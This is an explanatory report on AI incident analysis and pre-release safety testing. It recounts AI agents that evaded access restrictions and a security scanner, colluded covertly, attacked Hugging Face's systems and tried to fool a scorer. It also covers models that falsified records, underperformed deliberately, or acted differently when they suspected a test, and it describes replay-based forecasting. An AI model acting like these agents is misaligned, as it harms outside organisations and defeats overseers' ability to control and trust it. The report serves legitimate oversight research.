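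After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This gap came more from OpenAI's process than from any difficulty in eliciting sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of release testing. Tests could also detect sycophancy, as Anthropic's did that summer. Difficulty in eliciting it may still have played a small part, because OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, and a test without that memory would miss them.

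OpenAI also knew that expert testers had doubts about the update, but launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this decision wrong. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is unclear how many good updates it would block if it always followed such doubts.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative. Until then, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

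### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods took unauthorised actions during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these actions.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions called for publishing results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its access, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method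 and used it in their own entries.

A test that stopped after half an hour would have shown the model staying within its restrictions. The benchmark ran long enough, but it measured skill at training language models, so its score would not have reflected the unauthorised post.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and said so, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result that nobody would approve.

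OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

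That judgement is debatable. One action they missed was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out before running. Its severity was low if OpenAI counts only the harm that occurred, but higher if it counts the harm the model's decision could have caused. OpenAI restored limited access and reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

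### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious of the three incidents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an academic benchmark that tests whether models can exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and gave some agents far more tokens than customers can use. Both choices follow the usual advice on elicitation, but they made the test more dangerous. OpenAI later found that agents with more tokens were more likely to join in the misconduct.

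OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate an incident involving its AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

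Because of a mistake in the benchmark, many of the agents that joined in had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

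The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and worked together on ways to fool it. OpenAI had not built such a check, as far as Wijk and colleagues know. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions. The difference matters for future testing because a model that doesn't steal answers might still tamper with the scoring.

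The agents cooperated to achieve things that none could have achieved alone. One agent gave assignments to many others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. OpenAI linked the two on 20 July and disclosed its agents' role the next day.

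But OpenAI had seen earlier signs of the same behaviour. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other, and an internal team observed the messages and unauthorised internet access. In late June, a security alert led staff to find agents exchanging messages in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. OpenAI reported that the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

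Training had probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the attacking. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply. A test that counted every unauthorised message equally would have shown little change. The records existed during training, but OpenAI measured these rates only after the attack.

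### Whether OpenAI had tested for coordination

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on 9 July, when the agents were already exchanging messages. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models it covers, took part in the attack. The card's alignment tests, including those by outside organisations, cover deception, sabotage, metagaming and unwanted actions by individual agents, but not whether separate agents would coordinate without permission.

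This suggests a gap but does not prove one, because OpenAI may have run tests that it reported elsewhere or did not publish. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is stronger evidence. In it, OpenAI says that it is developing tests of communication between agents and that this work draws on the incident.

The risk was already known. The EU's Code of Practice had listed collusion between AI systems, and researchers had built benchmarks for multi-agent safety. OpenAI also had evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol would break rules when working alone. In UK AISI's cyber tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples. On one impossible task, it ran code on an external service and triggered a security alert at AISI.

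Testing Sol for coordination might still not have prevented the attack, because the internal research model was responsible for much of it. A system card would not normally cover that model, since OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI now says it will run alignment tests throughout a model's life, including on models it uses only internally.

### Tests built from incidents

After the attack, OpenAI built a test from some of ExploitGym's hardest problems. It planted decoys in the surrounding systems that an agent could attack to get an answer without solving its assigned problem. Other new tests look for unauthorised communication. In one of these, an agent finds a message board that encourages it to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. The GPT-6 Astra card compares two models on these tests:

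| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Considered whether other agents were present and could be contacted | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the decoy test, although it did penalise cheating on other tasks. If so, Astra's result is evidence that what the model learned carried over to a new situation. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and that finding no attacks on them does not show the model would respect every limit.

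Astra's perfect score on one test built from an incident did not guarantee safe behaviour on a similar one. UK AISI also built a test from recent incidents, in which Astra faced difficult cybersecurity problems and appeared to have internet access. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated runs (12%). When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often identified the environment as a possible simulation, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

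*GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is unjustified to treat some of the model's better-looking behaviour as good news about its alignment rather than a warning sign.

Tests built from incidents can also exaggerate progress, because developers choose the cases in which an older model failed. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of 1,000 prompts, with unrelated failures. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the new model will fail about 10 of them. Failures appear to have fallen by 90%, although the two models are equally reliable on the full set. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in its jailbreak test, on which it expected older models to do worse because the attacks were built to defeat those models. Developers can reduce this bias by also including failures of the new model and a random sample of ordinary tasks.

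Despite these limits, tests built from incidents are useful. OpenAI reports that when its long-running model improved on such tests, it also behaved more safely in internal use. The tests also help a developer notice if an old problem returns.

A suite that grows in this way becomes a record of past failures. According to OpenAI, the system cards for GPT-6.2 describe tests for circumventing restrictions, misleading users, taking improper actions, unauthorised coordination and violating the Model Spec. Most of these categories match something that went wrong in the incidents of 2026. As described, the coordination tests check whether an agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents, but not whether it starts such an exchange or recruits others, both of which happened before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Astra card, none of its measurements covers communication between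 agents working for the same user in the same coding harness, even though OpenAI had already noticed such communication in internal testing.

Tests built from past incidents therefore do little to find new kinds of failure. Finding those requires an open-ended search, such as one run by an auditing agent.

### Why incidents do not give failure rates

To calculate how often a failure occurs, we need to know how many times it could have occurred. Reports of incidents usually leave this out. Even with that number, the count depends on how many failures the developer noticed and how many it published:

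published incidents = number of runs × failure rate × share noticed × share published.

Suppose a developer publishes six incidents from a million runs. If it noticed half of all failures and published half of those, the true rate is 24 per million. If it noticed a tenth and published a tenth of those, the rate is 600 per million. The same six published incidents are therefore consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 25.

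The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is unusual because it gives a rough total for the number of agents. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% communicated and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But these percentages do not predict how another agent would behave. The agents influenced one another, so the 700 that joined were not 700 independent failures. If the first few had never found a way to communicate, close to none might have joined. The rate also depends on the number of impossible tasks, the agents' token budgets and the safeguards in place. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym tests.

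Changes in incident counts are also hard to interpret. A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even if its models have become safer. OpenAI notes that users and tasks change over time, which makes it hard to compare models, and that monitors can miss misbehaviour. When a safeguard blocks an action, the developer also cannot see what the model would have done next. Findings from internal use reflect the work of OpenAI's researchers and may not apply to customers.

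### Why disclosure is selective

An incident that harms an outside organisation may become public because the victim reports it, as Hugging Face did. If nobody outside the developer notices, the public usually has to rely on the developer to disclose the incident. OpenAI staff saw agents gain unauthorised internet access in May 2026, but the company's technical report on those events came out in late August.

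Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* covers six incidents that OpenAI published under a new reporting framework. One model used someone's exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures, then invented the figures when it couldn't find them. Another agent, which had to cite a web page for its answer, uploaded the answer to the internet and cited itself. OpenAI acknowledged that it had been publishing such cases less often than it would like, and said the framework should help it publish them faster.

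Companies have reasons to withhold incident reports, which can embarrass them, reveal trade secrets or help attackers. A company that discloses many incidents may also look less safe than one that discloses none, even if it discloses more only because it monitors its models more closely. Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare developers.

Outside investigators can check a company's account only as far as the company allows. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators therefore could not confirm OpenAI's explanation that training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read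 closely, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

Wijk and colleagues did not accept payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also say that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

METR has called for broader investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigations would examine which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish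 the basic facts sooner.

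## Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can learn from incidents how a model behaves in real use, but only after it has had the chance to do harm. Deployment simulation gives them some of the same information before release. They take conversations people had with an older model and have the new model write the next reply. They don't have to guess what users will ask, and the new model sees few of the cues that mark an artificial test.

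### How a replay works

The most detailed study of the method comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample conversations.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
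2. **Write new replies.** The new model answers each message in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. **Search for new failures.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. **Freeze the forecast.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a grader, a model that decides which replies count as failures. The share of replies that fail in each category is the forecast.
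5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the same grader goes through the new model's real conversations, and the developer compares the two rates.

If 30 of 200,000 replayed replies contain a given failure, the forecast is 15 failures per 100,000 replies. Evaluators can't get such a forecast from difficult prompts unless they weight the results by how common each type of request is, as Yu and colleagues did. A random sample of conversations doesn't need this weighting because it already contains each type in its natural proportion.

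Replays also take less work for each new release. OpenAI says that traditional tests need custom prompts and setups, while deployment simulation needs its infrastructure built only once and then reuses old conversations and existing graders.

### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. They covered the releases of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample left out business accounts, coding sessions in Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

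The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a search.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replays more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For the earlier releases, the researchers worked out afterwards what they would have predicted from replays.

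The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had previously caused failures. Both methods cover nine categories of harmful content. Across three changes from one model to another, this gives 27 cases in which a category's rate could rise or fall.

| Change in the real rate | Replays predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
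|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The replays did better than the difficult prompts only on the larger changes, which matter more for a release decision. In five of those 13 cases the replays were right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five involve extremist content. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction, although the rate in actual use changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. Some of those rates are based on very few cases.

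Across all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The correlation between the two on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, but some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation.

### Where the forecasts failed

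A developer could also forecast simply by assuming that every rate will stay the same, and the GPT-5.4 replays gave no overall improvement on this. Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers had chosen to score each forecast p against the observed rate q with a standard measure of error:

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

The replays had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average loss was slightly higher. Some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies, show why:

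| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

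The replays predicted the tripling of invented tool results almost exactly. But this measure gives common failures the most weight, and the poor forecast for untrue facts cancelled the gain from invented tool results. The error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A developer relying on them would have expected the model to be safer than it was.

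The replays gave more accurate rates than difficult prompts in six of nine categories, and the average difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmed. The forecasts made before the release had not beaten either alternative by a significant margin.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write replies in conversations that users had really held with GPT-5.4. This splits the forecast error into two factors:

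forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations / real rate).

The first factor measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures how far the replay environment differed from the product. The second was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the replays generated text with different software from the product's, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better.

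Using more recent conversations might also help, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. However, OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts during those weeks.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. A user may believe the answer has a source. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations over the period they studied. Their automated audit found the behaviour in replays of GPT-5.1, so they conclude that the audit would have found it before release.

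This is encouraging but limited evidence that replays reveal unknown failures. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. One success also doesn't show how many other behaviours an audit would miss.

The GPT-5.4 forecast is another reason for caution, because the replays showed calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 21 times as high. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, an audit of 200,000 replays would have had only three or four examples to find.

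An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that they would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and calculated that a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would almost certainly occur that often. The assumption is untested for subtle behaviours. Even if it holds, a failure just below that rate could happen nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

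### How often models recognise a test

A replay should be hard to tell from real use, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They compared real conversations, replays and traditional tests, including deception scenarios, impossible coding tasks, SWE-Bench and competition mathematics. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other copies read the model's reasoning for signs that it was metagaming or suspected its alignment was being tested.

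| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judged the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| Model reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

On all three measures, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

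The first row measures whether GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that the model noticed during the task, and the much lower figures in the other rows suggest that it often didn't, or at least didn't write it down. The replays in this comparison also used GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, which could give the new one an extra clue that it is being tested.

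OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces where models' reasoning about being tested comes from. During part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests at that stage. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on capability tests. The increase also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

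Later training had mixed effects. On one test, in which a model can falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and the falsification almost disappeared. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become more honest or had learned to omit thoughts about oversight from its written reasoning. On another test, where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

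### Why awareness can bias results either way

Suppose a model thinks it is in a test in a share a of cases, and that its failure rate is f_aware in those cases and f_unaware in the rest. If the test and real use are otherwise alike, then

test rate − real rate = (a_test − a_real) × (f_aware − f_unaware).

Models suspect a test more often during tests than in real use, so the first bracket is positive. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse.

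Several experiments have found that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the rest. If the suspicion caused this difference, and the model suspected half of all tests but never suspected real use, tests would show an unsafe rate of 31.5% when the rate in real use was 39%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two experiments that suggest the suspicion does cause better behavior. In one, awareness of being tested made Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests, and in the other, reasoning about evaluation made models take fewer covert actions.

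A newer model may react to being told that it is being tested, even if an older one did not. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick test on a single task, which its author calls very tentative. After peralice added a line telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

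OpenAI found the opposite bias in the study behind its finding about metagaming and warnings. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones, which came from Codex.

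The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the result. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting it, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material they read). A model that expects planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it comes across.

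The guesses might only have reflected how confusing each case was, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that the guessed objective affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that it explains the gap between tests and real use, because the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

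Evaluation awareness can also distort capability scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find the answers by searching, twice worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried to do this 16 other times across the 1,266 problems.

Evaluators cannot correct for all this by discarding every attempt in which a model mentions a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that such mentions may be an unreliable measure of awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The problem is also growing. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Evaluators can detect bias in either direction by comparing forecasts with real use after release, even without knowing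 what the model was thinking, but by then the model is already in use.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Chat conversations are easier to replay than agent sessions because the new model only has to write text. An agent also reads files, runs commands and sends network requests, and the results depend on the state of systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

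Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions of OpenAI employees and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
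- read-only access to network services

A copy of GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is no better than guessing.

The result applies only to GPT-5.4 as the judge. The same model ran the simulation, and the researchers had refined both sets of instructions over eight rounds, so a stronger judge might notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI has since warned that flaws in simulated tool responses can reveal that a replay is artificial even when the task comes from real use. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Sessions that depended heavily on outside systems may be harder to simulate and more dangerous.

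### Replays with public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't run this kind of test on private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them.

Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

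Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often in a category, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This accuracy is high enough to help an outsider decide what to investigate but too low to support a release decision.

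Outsiders also can't normally read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its conversations took place with earlier versions of ChatGPT. It also contains few long tasks involving tools, the kind of work in which OpenAI's agents caused the incidents of 2026.

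### New uses and longer conversations

A forecast assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. That assumption can fail when a model gains new tools or becomes good enough for work that nobody gave its predecessor. Replays of ordinary chats could not have predicted the coordination between agents that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because those conversations contained no other agents to contact. Williams and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

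Because a replay covers one reply, it can also miss failures that build up as the user and the model respond to each other. If the older model discouraged a user's delusions, the saved conversation will not contain the increasingly deluded messages that a more agreeable model might have encouraged. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own also changed no category's rate by more than about 2.5-fold. The effect could be larger if the two models behaved less alike.

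### Forecasting rare failures

Even a million random replays would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about chemistry, which make up one in 1,000 of the total. It then happens once in 10,000 chemistry conversations, so a sample of 100,000 of them would contain about ten failures. Dividing the failure rate in that sample by 1,000 gives the overall rate. The developer has to know which conversations are risky, and auditing agents can help identify them.

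Another approach uses a small test to estimate the risk of failures that may appear only in a larger one. A model can give different replies to the same query, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Even if a small test produces no failures, some of its queries may have a higher p than the rest. They found that the highest p in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries, so they could estimate how high it would be in a much larger set.

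Evaluators can convert each query's probability p of producing the behaviour to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Evaluators can fit that line to the top scores in a small sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in a million (10⁻⁶), so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, so p reaches 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about 10^−2.7 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, although the test of 1,000 queries had probably not produced it at all.

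Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours included help with making dangerous chemicals and power-seeking actions. The method requires evaluators to name the behaviour in advance and to estimate very small probabilities accurately. It also relies on later queries resembling the sample, so, like a replay, it can't account for a new kind of use.
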